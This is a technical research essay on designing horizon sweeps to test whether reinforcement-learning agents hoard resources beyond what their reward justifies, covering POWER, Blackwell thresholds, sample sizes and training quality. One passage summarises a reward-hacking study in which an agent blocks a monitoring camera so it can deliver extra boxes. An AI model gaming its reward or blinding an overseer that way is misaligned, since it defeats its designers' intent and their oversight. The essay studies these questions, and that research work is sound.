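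When the linear program is too large, ordinary value iteration can trace the same trade-off. The experimenter adds a small bonus to the reward for each unit of stock held per step, solves the problem again, and raises the bonus until the loss in the original reward reaches the limit. The same method can describe a trained agent by the smallest bonus that would make its stock optimal. For the five workshop agents with 0, 2, 6, 15 and 70 machines, that bonus is 0 at γ = 0.5, then about 0.17, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.006 units per machine per step. The agent with 21 surplus machines needs a much smaller bonus to explain its purchases than the agent at γ = 0.75 with one surplus machine. By this measure, the last four agents become less acquisitive as the horizon grows.

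### Two sweeps with planners

Researchers have already run planners across a range of horizons, though not to measure how much an agent accumulates. At Gladstone AI, Harris computed POWER on grids and mazes, using software the company later released as POWERplay. The program drew a random reward between 0 and 1 for each cell, found the optimal policy by value iteration, and averaged the results over many draws. It repeated this for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99.

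At short horizons, POWER depended on a cell's immediate surroundings. All the junctions in a maze had about the same POWER, corridors had less and dead ends had the least. At long horizons, cells near the middle of the maze had the most POWER because they were close to everything else. A junction near the edge could be ten or more steps from the best cell, while one near the centre was never more than seven steps away. Harris found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells and summarised it as POWER concentrating in fewer, more central states as the horizon grows.

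This concentration is relative, because POWER rose everywhere in these grids as the horizon lengthened and the animation of the sweep rescales its colours for each discount factor. An agent in a maze can usually step back to its previous cell, so Turner and colleagues' limit for reversible moves implies that neighbouring cells differ in POWER by at most about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Strong colour contrasts on the map may therefore represent small differences in POWER.

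The second sweep comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward hacking, which is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Its Camera Dropbox environment is a small grid, usually four cells by four, with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to deliver one box, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then deliver both.

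Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent planned, from 1 to 50 (the full length of an episode), by changing the number of passes of value iteration. In their main experiments, the agent also received an approval reward for moves that looked promising to a simulated overseer. With perfect approval, an agent that planned only one step ahead behaved as intended. When they made the approval noisy or removed it, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. As the horizon grew, the agent went from failing to delivering one box, and then to blocking the camera.

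The version without approval is the cleanest horizon sweep, because when approval is included, a longer horizon also sums more of it. A second box is worth up to 100 extra steps, so blocking the camera is worthwhile once the planning horizon covers both deliveries. When Farquhar and colleagues required more boxes to block the camera, the agent could plan further ahead before it began to cheat.

An appendix repeats only the two extremes of the experiment with PPO, averaging over ten training runs for each method. Agents that optimised one step at a time, with approval, learned to deliver one box, and agents that optimised over the whole episode learned to block the camera. The appendix doesn't show where between those extremes a trained agent would switch.

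Neither experiment measures accumulation. POWERplay measures how useful a position would be to agents with random goals, rather than what any one agent does, and its grids contain nothing to store. Harris suggests plotting POWER along an agent's path to see whether it rises while the agent positions itself and then falls as it approaches its goal, which would come closer to measuring accumulation. Camera Dropbox records behaviour, but the boxes are not a stock the agent can keep. The two planner sweeps also don't measure a learned disposition. Blocking the camera is the optimal response to the reward the agent received, so subtracting the optimum would hide the blocking.

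### Learners compared with rational savers

Economists have compared learning agents with optimal savers, which is much closer to measuring excess stock. In *Learning from zero*, Shi (2022) used the growth model with random harvests, α = 0.4 and a discount factor γ of 0.99. This randomness doesn't change the optimal saving share, which is αγ, or 39.6 per cent. Shi trained three agents that began with no knowledge of the environment or their own preferences and differed only in how much they experimented with their saving.

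The agent that explored a moderate amount came close to the optimal policy. After a permanent change in how the harvests varied, the agent that explored least consumed almost everything it had, while the one that explored most invested nearly everything. All three had the same reward function and discount factor (γ = 0.99), so the training setup alone could produce far too much or far too little accumulation. Shi didn't vary the discount factor, so the results don't show whether these errors would grow with the horizon.

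In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026), simulated households choose how much to save each quarter while moving in and out of work. A neural network estimates the future value of their savings, starting as a close copy of the rational solution. The households always take the action that looks best, without exploring, and then adjust the network according to how much better or worse things turned out than predicted.

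Over 50 quarters, the households drifted away from the rational policy and, on the whole, consumed more than a rational saver would. But those with more unemployment in their past consumed less than others with the same current income and assets. Kaplowitz compares this effect with a similar one in survey data, although the simulated effect is about a tenth as large. It arises because the network learns from job loss as a bad surprise, and the update lowers the estimated value of savings most around the amount the household has now. The estimated value of larger savings falls less, so saving more looks comparatively attractive.

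In this model, past unemployment adds no information about a household's future beyond its current job status and savings, so an optimal policy would ignore it. The extra saving comes from errors in the estimated values that depend on luck, and long simulations suggest it eventually fades. A horizon sweep therefore needs more than one agent per discount factor, because identical agents can end up with different stocks after different runs of luck. Giving the agents at each discount factor the same sequences of random events would remove some of this variation.

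### When the environment is too large to solve

Exact planning becomes impractical as an environment gains features, because each new feature multiplies the number of states. In a machine-maintenance problem from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, one part with 20 levels of wear gives 20 states, and four such parts give 160,000. An estimation method that runs value iteration repeatedly took 0.2 seconds on the smallest version and 164 seconds on the largest, and a few more parts would make it impractical to run.

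Sometimes the structure of the problem offers a way around this. The workshop could have thousands of machines and still be easy to solve, because each machine's income depends only on its place in the order, so we can consider the machines one at a time. When the structure doesn't help, the experimenter can build a smaller environment with the same rules, solve it exactly, and run the full sweep there. The result then applies to the smaller environment and may not carry over to the original.

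If the experiment must use the large environment, capping the stock gives a partial answer. The experimenter freezes the trained policy, blocks any purchase that would take the stock above some level, and compares discounted returns with and without the cap. In the workshop at γ = 0.99, capping the 70-machine agent at 49 raises its return by about 7 units. The experimenter can therefore tell, without knowing the optimum, that the extra machines were reducing the agent's return. A cap that fails to raise the return is less informative, because the agent may not have learned another use for the resources it saves.

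The experimenter can also bracket the optimal value. The trained agent's return is a lower limit, and solving an easier version of the problem, such as one in which the planner knows all future random events in advance, gives an upper limit. But even a narrow bracket around the value can allow a wide range of stocks. In the growth model, a gap of 3.6 per cent in consumption was compatible with 49 per cent more grain.

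Some standard benchmarks are small enough to solve after all, given enough engineering. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, released BRIDGE, a set of 155 environments with complete tables of every state, transition and reward. It includes 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 grid worlds. The environments range from tens of states to tens of millions, and episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. (In that paper, "effective horizon" is a measure of how far ahead an algorithm must search to find the best action, and has nothing to do with 1/(1−γ).)

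Laidlaw and colleagues used exact optima to check how often PPO, a standard learner, finds an optimal policy. It did so within 5 million steps in 95 of the 155 environments. In the other 60, more than a third of the total, an experimenter who treated the trained PPO agent as the optimal baseline would have been wrong.

They also found that many of the environments require little planning. In 104 of them, an agent acts optimally if it always picks the action that would be best if it acted at random afterwards. Such environments may be poor places to look for the effects of far-sightedness, but the result is for undiscounted episodes, so an experimenter would have to recheck it at each γ.

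BRIDGE would need adapting for a horizon sweep. Laidlaw and colleagues used γ = 1 throughout, but anyone with the tables can solve them again at other discount factors. The experimenter would also have to choose games with something to store, and the short episodes would hide differences between very high discount factors. Every environment is also deterministic and starts from the same state, so an agent can succeed by learning a fixed sequence of actions. An agent that has memorised when to pick things up might keep doing so after they became worthless, and would look acquisitive only because of that memorisation.

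## Choosing discount values, reward functions and sample sizes

An experimenter can use a planner to check, before training any agents, whether the optimal policy depends on the discount factor. Sometimes it doesn't, as in the capped workshop with random rewards, where an optimal agent goes straight to the best number of machines at every discount factor above zero. If trained agents' holdings change with the discount factor there, the change must come from training, because the optimum stays the same. Such a sweep is a useful control, but it can't show how agents respond when a longer horizon makes gathering worthwhile.

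### When a longer horizon changes the optimal policy

Turner and colleagues call a discount factor an "optimal policy shift" if the set of optimal policies for a given reward function changes there. The original workshop has many such shifts, at effective horizons of 3 steps, 5 steps, 7 steps and so on, because the nth machine's discounted income reaches its price of 2 at an effective horizon of 2n + 1 steps.

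In Theorem 5.3 of the December 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues identify the deterministic environments in which a shift is possible, assuming that reward depends only on the state. Informally, the agent must be able to trade a smaller immediate reward for a larger later one. Formally, the agent must be able to step from its starting state to either of two states, A and B, and there must be a state C that it can reach in one step from B but not from A. Also, either the agent can't step directly from the start to C, or A leads neither back to itself nor to B. This last condition excludes detours that are never worth taking. For example, if the agent can stay at A and can also step straight to C, then whenever going through B is better than staying at A, going straight to C is better still. The workshop with random rewards doesn't meet the condition for this reason.

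Their small example has four states. From the start, the agent can move to a state that gives a reward of r on every step and stay there, or spend one step without reward on the way to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step. The values of the two routes are in the ratio r to γ, so the optimal policy switches from the first route to the second as γ rises past r. A designer can therefore choose where the switch happens by setting r. Setting r to 0.9 puts it at an effective horizon of 10 steps, and setting r to 0.99 puts it at 100.

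Even where the optimal first action can change with the discount factor γ, for many reward functions it doesn't. In the five-state fork, the value of going right moves from the hub's reward towards the best reward beyond it as γ rises. The optimal first action changes only if the reward on the left lies between those two. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the optimal first action switches from left to right for a quarter of reward functions and from right to left for a twelfth. The other two-thirds have the same optimal first action at every γ, so they provide a control within the sweep.

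### The Blackwell discount factor as a control

In a finite environment, the shifts stop once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which the set of optimal policies stays the same, and prove that every finite MDP has one. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies from the same state are either equal at every γ or equal at only finitely many. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a last γ below 1 at which the values of any two of them cross, and their ranking can't change above it.

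The threshold can be higher than the discount factor where the final lasting change in the optimal policy occurs. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent chooses once among three actions worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The second action is best between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, and the first is best on either side. But the third action ties with the first at exactly γ = 3/4, which is therefore the Blackwell discount factor. If a sweep includes γ = 0.75, some agents might take the third action only at that value, without losing any reward.

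Grand-Clément and Petrik introduced the threshold as a way to compute policies that maximise average reward. Using it as an experimental control is an inference from its definition. Above the threshold, the optimal policies are the same at every discount factor. If trained agents hold more as γ rises further, a change in the optimal policies can't explain the increase, but worse training, exploration or learned acquisitiveness could.

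To apply this in the workshop, the designer has to limit the number of profitable machines but leave room to buy more. Suppose there are jobs for only nine machines and space for 100, and every machine after the ninth costs 2 units and earns nothing. The last shift is at an effective horizon of 19 steps, or γ ≈ 0.947. At 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps, an optimal agent owns nine machines. If the trained agents own 9, 11, 14 and 20, the whole rise needs another explanation. (A cap of nine machines would give the same threshold but would make overbuying impossible.)

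The experimenter should compare the stocks after a fixed number of steps, because a discounted average gives later steps more weight as γ rises and so can change even when behaviour doesn't. If several policies remain optimal above the threshold, the control applies to the range of stocks they produce.

Another control keeps the optimal policies the same at every discount factor by adjusting the rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that this is always possible in a finite environment. The designer solves the environment once, at some discount factor, to get the optimal value V of each state. At a new discount factor γ′, the reward for a state s becomes

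V(s) − γ′ × (average V of the next state under an optimal policy)

In the four-state example with r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the longer route is optimal. Its unpaid state has a value of 9 and leads to a state with a value of 10. With the same rewards and γ′ = 0.5, the agent would prefer the shorter route. The formula raises the reward in the unpaid state from 0 to 4, and the rewards in the two final states from 0.8 and 1 to 4 and 5. This makes the longer route optimal again and restores the original state values. Using the formula as a control is also an inference, and a drawback is that agents receive different rewards at each setting, which may affect how well they learn.

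### How near to 1 the threshold can lie

The first of these controls is practical only if training can succeed at discount factors above the threshold. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, improve the known limits on where it can lie. Their bound covers environments with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. Converted to an effective horizon, the threshold is at most

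1 + 4 × W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounding down. With ten states, transitions decided by a coin flip (M = 2) and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, this comes to about 950,000 steps. The 2023 bound from Grand-Clément and Petrik would be about 10²⁷⁴ steps for the same environment.

Some environments have γ thresholds extremely close to 1. In a construction by Allamigeon and colleagues with n states, the agent can repeatedly give up 1 unit of reward for a chance to win n − 1 coin flips in a row, and winning brings 1 unit per step forever. With 20 states, the chance of winning is one in 524,288. The gamble is worthwhile only if the effective horizon is longer than about half a million steps, or γ is above 0.999998.

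Without random transitions, the bound is much lower. For ten states and the same rewards, it is 1,849 steps, and Allamigeon and colleagues prove a tighter bound for large deterministic environments. The threshold still depends on the size of the rewards. In the four-state example, it is a million steps when r = 0.999999. If rewards could be any real numbers, there would be no general bound.

These are worst cases, but the experimenter can usually calculate the threshold for a small environment directly. Allamigeon and colleagues show that a policy is optimal at a given discount factor if no change to its action in a single state would improve it. The experimenter can write the gain from each such change to the planner's policy as a function of γ and find where it reaches zero. The policy is certain to stay optimal between the nearest zeros on either side of the planner's γ. If there are no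 zeros between that γ and 1, ignoring changes whose gain is zero at every γ, then that γ is above the threshold. With 50 states and four actions, this takes 150 comparisons, although there are about 10³⁰ possible policies.

The growth model has no such plateau because its stock can take any value and its optimal saving share is proportional to γ. The curve still becomes almost flat, as the optimal stock rises only about 2 per cent between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. Solving the model on a grid produces a threshold, but only because the grid makes the number of states finite.

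### Spacing the discount values

Evenly spaced discount factors put most of a sweep's runs at short horizons. The table compares two ways of choosing seven values with the same endpoints, using the original workshop.

| Setting | γ, evenly spaced | Machines worth buying | γ, horizon doubled each time | Machines worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.582 | 0 | 0.750 | 1 |
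| 3 | 0.664 | 0 | 0.875 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.746 | 1 | 0.938 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.828 | 2 | 0.969 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.910 | 5 | 0.984 | 31 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 63 | 0.992 | 63 |

If the discount values are evenly spaced, nearly all the change in the optimum happens between the last two settings, and a single unusual result at γ = 0.992 could determine the whole slope. Doubling the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), at each setting spreads the change across the sweep. In the workshop, it also avoids ties, because the optimum shifts at odd effective horizons and the doubled horizons are all even.

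At long horizons, rounding the discount factor can change the optimal number of machines. An effective horizon of 512 steps requires γ = 0.99805, at which 255 machines are worth buying. Rounding γ to 0.998 shortens the horizon to 500 steps and lowers the optimal number to 249. The planner should use exactly the discount factor in the training script.

The experimenter should then adjust the discount values so that they lie on both sides of each shift that matters, at some distance from it. Near a shift, two different policies earn almost the same reward, and an agent can settle on either. In the four-state example with r = 0.9, the longer route is only 1 per cent better at γ = 0.91 but almost 6 per cent better at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.8, the shorter route is 12.5 per cent better. Discounts of 0.8 and 0.95, which give effective horizons of 5 and 20 steps, therefore test this shift much better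 than horizons of 9 and 11 steps would.

A coarse set of discount factors can also miss shifts in the optimal policy completely. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that a designer can make the optimal policy switch back and forth between two policies at any chosen discount factors. In one of their examples, which has six states, the optimal action changes at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An experimenter who tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would find the same optimal action each time and might conclude that the horizon made no difference. Running the planner at several hundred discount factors before choosing a few for training makes this mistake much less likely, and it takes little time in a small environment.

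### A sweep with ten discount values

In the ten-value foraging sweep by Samiei and colleagues, performance peaked at an effective horizon of 16 or 32 steps, depending on how spread out the rewards were. Larger discount factors did better when there were fewer rewards to find. The agents learned by Expected SARSA, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the last action towards the reward plus the discount factor γ times the average estimate for the next action. The main results are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds.

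The drop in performance at the longest horizons must come from learning rather than from the optimal policy. Samiei and colleagues scored agents by their undiscounted total reward, which is what training at γ = 1 aims to maximise, so a perfect learner at γ = 1 would collect at least as much as any agent trained at a lower discount factor. One possible reason for the drop is that the table recorded only the agent's position and direction, so the agent couldn't tell which rewards it had already taken.

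The sweep changed how agents learned as well as their objective. This version of Expected SARSA also applies each correction to recent steps, multiplying its weight by 0.8γ for each step back. This multiplier is 0.4 at γ = 0.5 and 0.8 at γ = 1, so long-horizon agents passed information further back along their path. An experimenter could adjust the 0.8 to keep the multiplier constant across values of γ, at least in some runs, to test whether this difference affects the results.

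In two other tasks, with five seeds each, the best effective horizons were longer, at between 32 and 512 steps for reaching a distant goal and 128 steps for collecting a large reward before it disappeared. A peak's location in one environment is therefore a poor guide to its location in another. A sweep needs several intermediate values, because testing only the shortest and longest horizons can't reveal a peak.

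### How many reward functions

The five-state fork shows how large an experiment might have to be. Going right is optimal for a share (3+γ)/6 of reward functions, which is 0.583 at γ = 0.5 and 0.665 at γ = 0.99. Suppose the experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5 per cent level. If each setting gets its own random sample of reward functions, the number needed per setting is approximately

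n = [1.96 √(2p(1−p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p is their average. The answer is about 550 reward functions per setting, or 1,100 trained agents, even if every agent learns perfectly.

Using the same reward functions at both settings reduces this to about 190 reward functions and 380 agents. Most reward functions have the same optimal action at both discount factors, so they add no noise to the comparison when they are used at both. The optimal action changes for only 16.3 per cent of reward functions, with 12.2 per cent switching from left to right and 4.1 per cent from right to left. The test is then whether switches to the right outnumber switches to the left.

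Training errors increase both numbers. The table shows what happens if every agent has a 10 per cent chance of taking the wrong branch, whatever its reward function.

| Design | Agents needed with perfect learning | Agents needed with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Different reward functions at each γ | 1,100 | 1,760 |
| Same reward functions at both γ | 380 | 1,040 |

Pairing still helps, but less than before, because it can't remove errors that occur independently in each run.

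A better environment can reduce the number of reward functions needed by more than pairing does. In the fork where the agent saves for ten steps before choosing among nine 1-cycles, the predicted share rises from 50 to 86 per cent over the same range of γ. Detecting that rise takes only about 25 reward functions per setting, even without pairing.

Those calculations concern whether agents follow the optimal curve. Excess gathering is often easier to detect, because the experimenter can use the planner to find the optimal choice for each reward function and subtract it. Suppose agents in the five-state fork wrongly go right for 2 per cent of reward functions at γ = 0.5 and for 10 per cent at γ = 0.99, and wrongly go left for 2 per cent at both. Their excess rises by 8 percentage points, almost the same as the change in the optimum. Detecting this rise takes about 190 agents per setting, even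 with different reward functions at each setting, compared with 550 for the change in the optimum.

### Two sources of variation

Results vary between reward functions and between training seeds for the same reward function. These two sources of variation need to be treated separately, because 50 training runs on one reward function, though informative about that function, reveal almost nothing about others.

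Suppose the experimenter fits a slope for each reward function: the change in excess stock each time the effective horizon doubles. The true slopes have a standard deviation of 2 machines across reward functions, and a single sweep measures any one slope with a random error of 4 machines. With R reward functions and S seeds each, the standard error of the average slope is

√(4/R + 16/(R × S))

With a budget of 200 sweeps, running ten reward functions with 20 seeds each gives a standard error of 0.69 machines, while running 100 reward functions with two seeds each gives 0.35. Treating the 200 sweeps from the ten reward functions as independent would give a standard error of about 0.32, less than half the correct 0.69.

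It is usually better to spend the budget on more reward functions, with at least two seeds for each so that the analyst can separate variation between reward functions from variation between seeds. The simplest valid analysis averages the seeds, calculates one slope per reward function and treats those slopes as the data. Alternatively, the analyst can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results to estimate how much the answer varies. It should draw whole reward functions first and then seeds within them.

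Results can vary greatly between seeds. Samiei and colleagues also tested a method that learns how to weight several discount factors. In one task it favoured a well-performing discount factor in four seeds and poorer ones in five, and they recommend running more seeds. With ten runs per setting, an ordinary t-test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same probability takes about 64 runs per setting.

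Researchers in reinforcement learning often summarise runs by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half so that a few failed runs don't dominate a comparison of algorithms. In a study of hoarding, this could discard the most important results, since one agent in ten might accumulate hundreds of machines while the others behave normally. The experimenter should plot every run and, alongside any average, report the share of agents whose excess accumulation passes a fixed threshold.

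### Fixing the test in advance

With ten discount factors, there are 45 possible pairwise comparisons. If the horizon had no effect, about two of them would still be significant at the 5 per cent level on average. The experimenter can avoid this by naming one main test before training begins, such as the average slope of excess stock on the logarithm of the effective horizon. (An undiscounted run has an infinite effective horizon, so it has to be reported separately.)

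The plan should also fix the unit of excess, because the choice of unit can reverse the sign of the slope. For the five original workshop agents, the slope is about 3.7 machines per doubling when excess is counted in surplus machines, but about −10 percentage points per doubling when it is measured as a share of the optimal stock (leaving out the agent at γ = 0.5). A straight-line fit can also miss a peak in the middle of the sweep, so the plan should include a second test that compares the middle with the ends.

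To conclude that the horizon has no meaningful effect, the experimenter needs an equivalence test, because a slope that isn't significantly different from zero may just mean the experiment was too small. The experimenter first chooses the smallest slope that would matter, say half a machine per doubling of the horizon in either direction, and then reports "no meaningful effect" only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

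For example, an estimated slope of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2 gives an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which passes. The same estimate with a standard error of 0.6 gives an interval from about −0.9 to 1.1. Neither slope differs significantly from zero, but the second result is inconclusive.

Showing that an effect is absent can take a larger experiment than finding one. If the true slope is zero and the variation is as assumed above, the experiment needs about 410 reward functions with two seeds each to have an 80 per cent chance of passing this test. The same test applies above the Blackwell discount factor, where the optimal stock is constant, to check whether the trained agents' stock is constant too.

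## Holding optimisation quality fixed across discount factors

The same algorithm with the same settings usually learns better at some discount factors than at others. Even a sweep with well-chosen discount factors and enough reward functions can therefore end up comparing a well-trained short-horizon agent with a badly trained long-horizon one, and the resulting errors can look like a preference for acquiring machines.

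### Why identical settings train unequally

A reward of 1 on every step gives a discounted return of 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A network whose value estimates start near zero must therefore raise them much more at long horizons. Most of that increase is irrelevant to the agent's choices, because it is the same for every state.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states that an agent visits in a fixed loop. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other two moves earn nothing. State A is worth 6.15 at γ = 0.8 and 101.01 at γ = 0.99, but at both settings it is worth only about 2 more than B. A 3 per cent error in the estimate of A's value would be larger than that difference at γ = 0.99 but much smaller than it at γ = 0.8.

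Differences in value between actions shrink in the same way. In an empty workshop, waiting one step before buying anything multiplies the best attainable value by γ. The delay therefore reduces that value by 10 per cent at γ = 0.9, 1 per cent at 0.99 and 0.1 per cent at 0.999. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove a bound on the data a learner needs. When returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound grows with the inverse square of such a gap. If the workshop followed that bound, each tenfold reduction in the gap would require a hundred times as much data.

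Returns also become noisier as γ rises. If each reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted return has a standard deviation of 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22.4 at 0.999. To detect the same difference in return between two actions, an agent would need about 95 times as many samples at γ = 0.999 as at 0.9.

Many simulated-robot tasks last 1,000 steps, and programmers usually train on them with γ = 0.99. Raising γ to 0.999 would match the objective better, but Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) report in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that this rarely works well. They suspect that the noisier estimates or the shrinking gaps are the cause.

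### Evidence from higher discount factors

The broadest test comes from Wan and colleagues, whose work on resets came up earlier. They trained four common algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 on 15 simulated-robot tasks that continue indefinitely. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run, and kept all other settings unchanged. The score was the final reward per step relative to that of a random policy, so a longer horizon should normally have helped.

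Performance fell in 53 of the 60 combinations, although some of the drops were tiny. On a task where a humanoid robot must move forward without falling over, PPO lost 42 per cent and DDPG 75 per cent. Performance improved in the other seven combinations. TD3 and SAC did about eight times as well on a swimming task without resets, but their starting scores were low, as no algorithm had learned to swim reasonably well in most runs. TD3 also gained 36 per cent on a task with a four-legged robot that could choose when to reset.

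A companion experiment suggests the size of the values is a large part of the problem. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. Yet when Wan and colleagues did this, scores fell in 59 of the 60 combinations, even after they subtracted the extra 100. Unsuitable settings may also have contributed to the losses at γ = 0.999, since the experiment used standard settings from episodic tasks, where the discount factor is usually 0.99.

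Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, tested five discount factors from 0.9 to 1 on a problem with a known optimum, leaving the other settings at their defaults. Their agent adjusts a search program while it runs, with the aim of finding a hidden string of bits quickly. For strings of 100 bits, a good policy takes about 150 steps, which is longer than the effective horizon at γ = 0.99.

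DDQN, an algorithm that learns action values, improved as its horizon grew to cover the whole episode. The ratio of its best policies' running time to the length of the string fell from 6.7 at γ = 0.9 to 5.5 at γ = 1, close to the optimum of 5.3. But the pattern reversed when Nguyen and colleagues lowered every reward by a constant to encourage exploration. This ratio then rose from 5.4 at γ = 0.99 to 5.6 at γ = 1, and a summary measure of the whole learning curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.34 to 4.26.

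Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between looking far enough ahead and learning stably. PPO gained little from the higher discount factors. In sample runs of a good policy, return variance stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew steeply with episode length at γ = 1. An experimenter therefore can't correct a sweep with a general rule about how much worse long-horizon training is, because the effect depends on the algorithm and even on a constant in the reward.

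### Reward centering

Naik and colleagues propose removing the part of the values that grows with the horizon. Under a given policy, a state's discounted value is roughly the average reward per step divided by 1−γ, plus a term for how much better or worse than average the state is. The division by 1−γ causes the growth, while the other term changes little as γ approaches 1. Reward centering estimates the average separately, in four steps:

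1. The agent keeps an estimate r̄ of its average reward per step.
2. After each action, it subtracts r̄ from the reward r.
3. It calculates the error in its value estimate, δ = r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s), where s is the old state and s′ the new one.
4. It adjusts V(s) by a small multiple of δ and r̄ by another.

An agent that learns only from its current policy can estimate r̄ with a simple running average. Many algorithms also learn from stored data that older policies produced, so a running average would describe the wrong policy. Updating r̄ with δ largely avoids this.

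Naik and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning on a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers. Without centering, the typical size of the learned values rose from 4.8 at γ = 0.5 to 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999. If the agent had earned as much per step at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.99, the typical size should have reached nearly 2,700, so the estimates had probably not converged when training ended. With centering, the values stayed between 0.1 and 0.6, and performance did not deteriorate as γ approached 1.

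Centering was less successful on the larger tasks of Wan and colleagues. On the humanoid robot task, raising γ to 0.999 lowered scores by 42 to 75 per cent without centering and by 3 to 13 per cent with it. But on a four-legged robot task without resets, TD3's score fell by 66 per cent with centering and 60 per cent without it, each measured against the same version's score at γ = 0.99. Wan and colleagues point out that none of the algorithms had solved that task at γ = 0.99 either.

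Centering suits a sweep in an endless environment because it leaves the planner's baseline unchanged. Subtracting a constant c from every reward lowers every policy's value by the same amount, c/(1−γ). In tasks where the agent can influence when an episode ends, centering can change the problem. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. After centering, every reward is zero, and the agent has no reason to go to the goal.

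A simpler adjustment is to multiply all rewards by 1−γ. This keeps the values in the same range as the original rewards and never changes the optimal policies. However, it shrinks the differences between actions by the same factor, so it helps only with settings that are sensitive to the absolute size of the values, such as the learning rate.

### Short horizons as regularisation

When data are scarce, a low discount factor can improve learning for a reason unrelated to patience. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that should care about the future at a rate γₑ but trains with a lower γ. For a standard method of learning values, they prove that this is equivalent to training at γₑ with an added penalty of

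(γₑ − γ)/(2γ) × V(s)²

provided that the rewards and learning rate are rescaled to match. If γₑ is 0.99, the multiplier is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero, so a few lucky observations are less likely to produce an extreme value. Statisticians call such a restraint regularisation.

Amit and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random four-by-four grids, scoring every policy at γ = 0.99 regardless of the discount used in training. With little data, agents trained at a lower γ came closer to the optimum than those trained at 0.99. In simulated robot tasks, training at about 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, while lower values generally did better with fewer steps.

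The same problem arises when an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how far such an agent falls short of the optimum at γₑ. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, it is

1/[(1−γ)²√N] + (γₑ−γ)/[(1−γ)(1−γₑ)]

where N is the amount of data. The first part covers errors from limited data, and the second is the penalty for training at the wrong discount factor. An agent in a horizon sweep is scored at its own γ, so only the first part applies. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 makes that part 100 times larger. The best attainable value may also be ten times larger, which leaves a tenfold increase in relative terms and would take 100 times as much data to offset. This is a worst-case limit, so actual learners may need much less.

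Hu and colleagues mixed 50 recordings of a moderately skilled policy with up to 100 recordings of random behaviour. On a hopping robot, a common algorithm trained at γ = 0.99 scored 52.5 without the random recordings and 1.5 with all of them. At γ = 0.95, its score fell only from 51.0 to 46.3. The best discount factor rose as the dataset grew.

Later results are mixed. In *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024), the best discount factor was below 0.99 in three of four robot tasks. But *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 was vital in a set of mazes where reward is rare, since a low γ may not carry the reward signal back far enough. Hu and colleagues had found 0.98 better than 0.99 in the larger of these mazes, with a different algorithm. In *Acceleration of crystal structure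 relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), higher discount factors made TD3 more stable when exploration noise was high, while lower ones worked better when it was low.

Scarce data will usually leave the long-horizon agents in a sweep further from their own optimum, but rare rewards could do the same to the short-horizon agents. The experimenter has to measure how well each agent has learned instead of assuming which agents are further from their optimum.

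### What to hold equal

The number of training steps is the easiest thing to hold equal, but long-horizon agents often need more of them. Equal tuning effort is fairer, and it prevents agents at γ = 0.99 from benefiting from settings that other researchers have already tuned for them. It still doesn't guarantee equally good policies. Nguyen and colleagues spent about a week searching for better PPO settings, which made training steadier but didn't improve the policies on strings of 100 bits or more.

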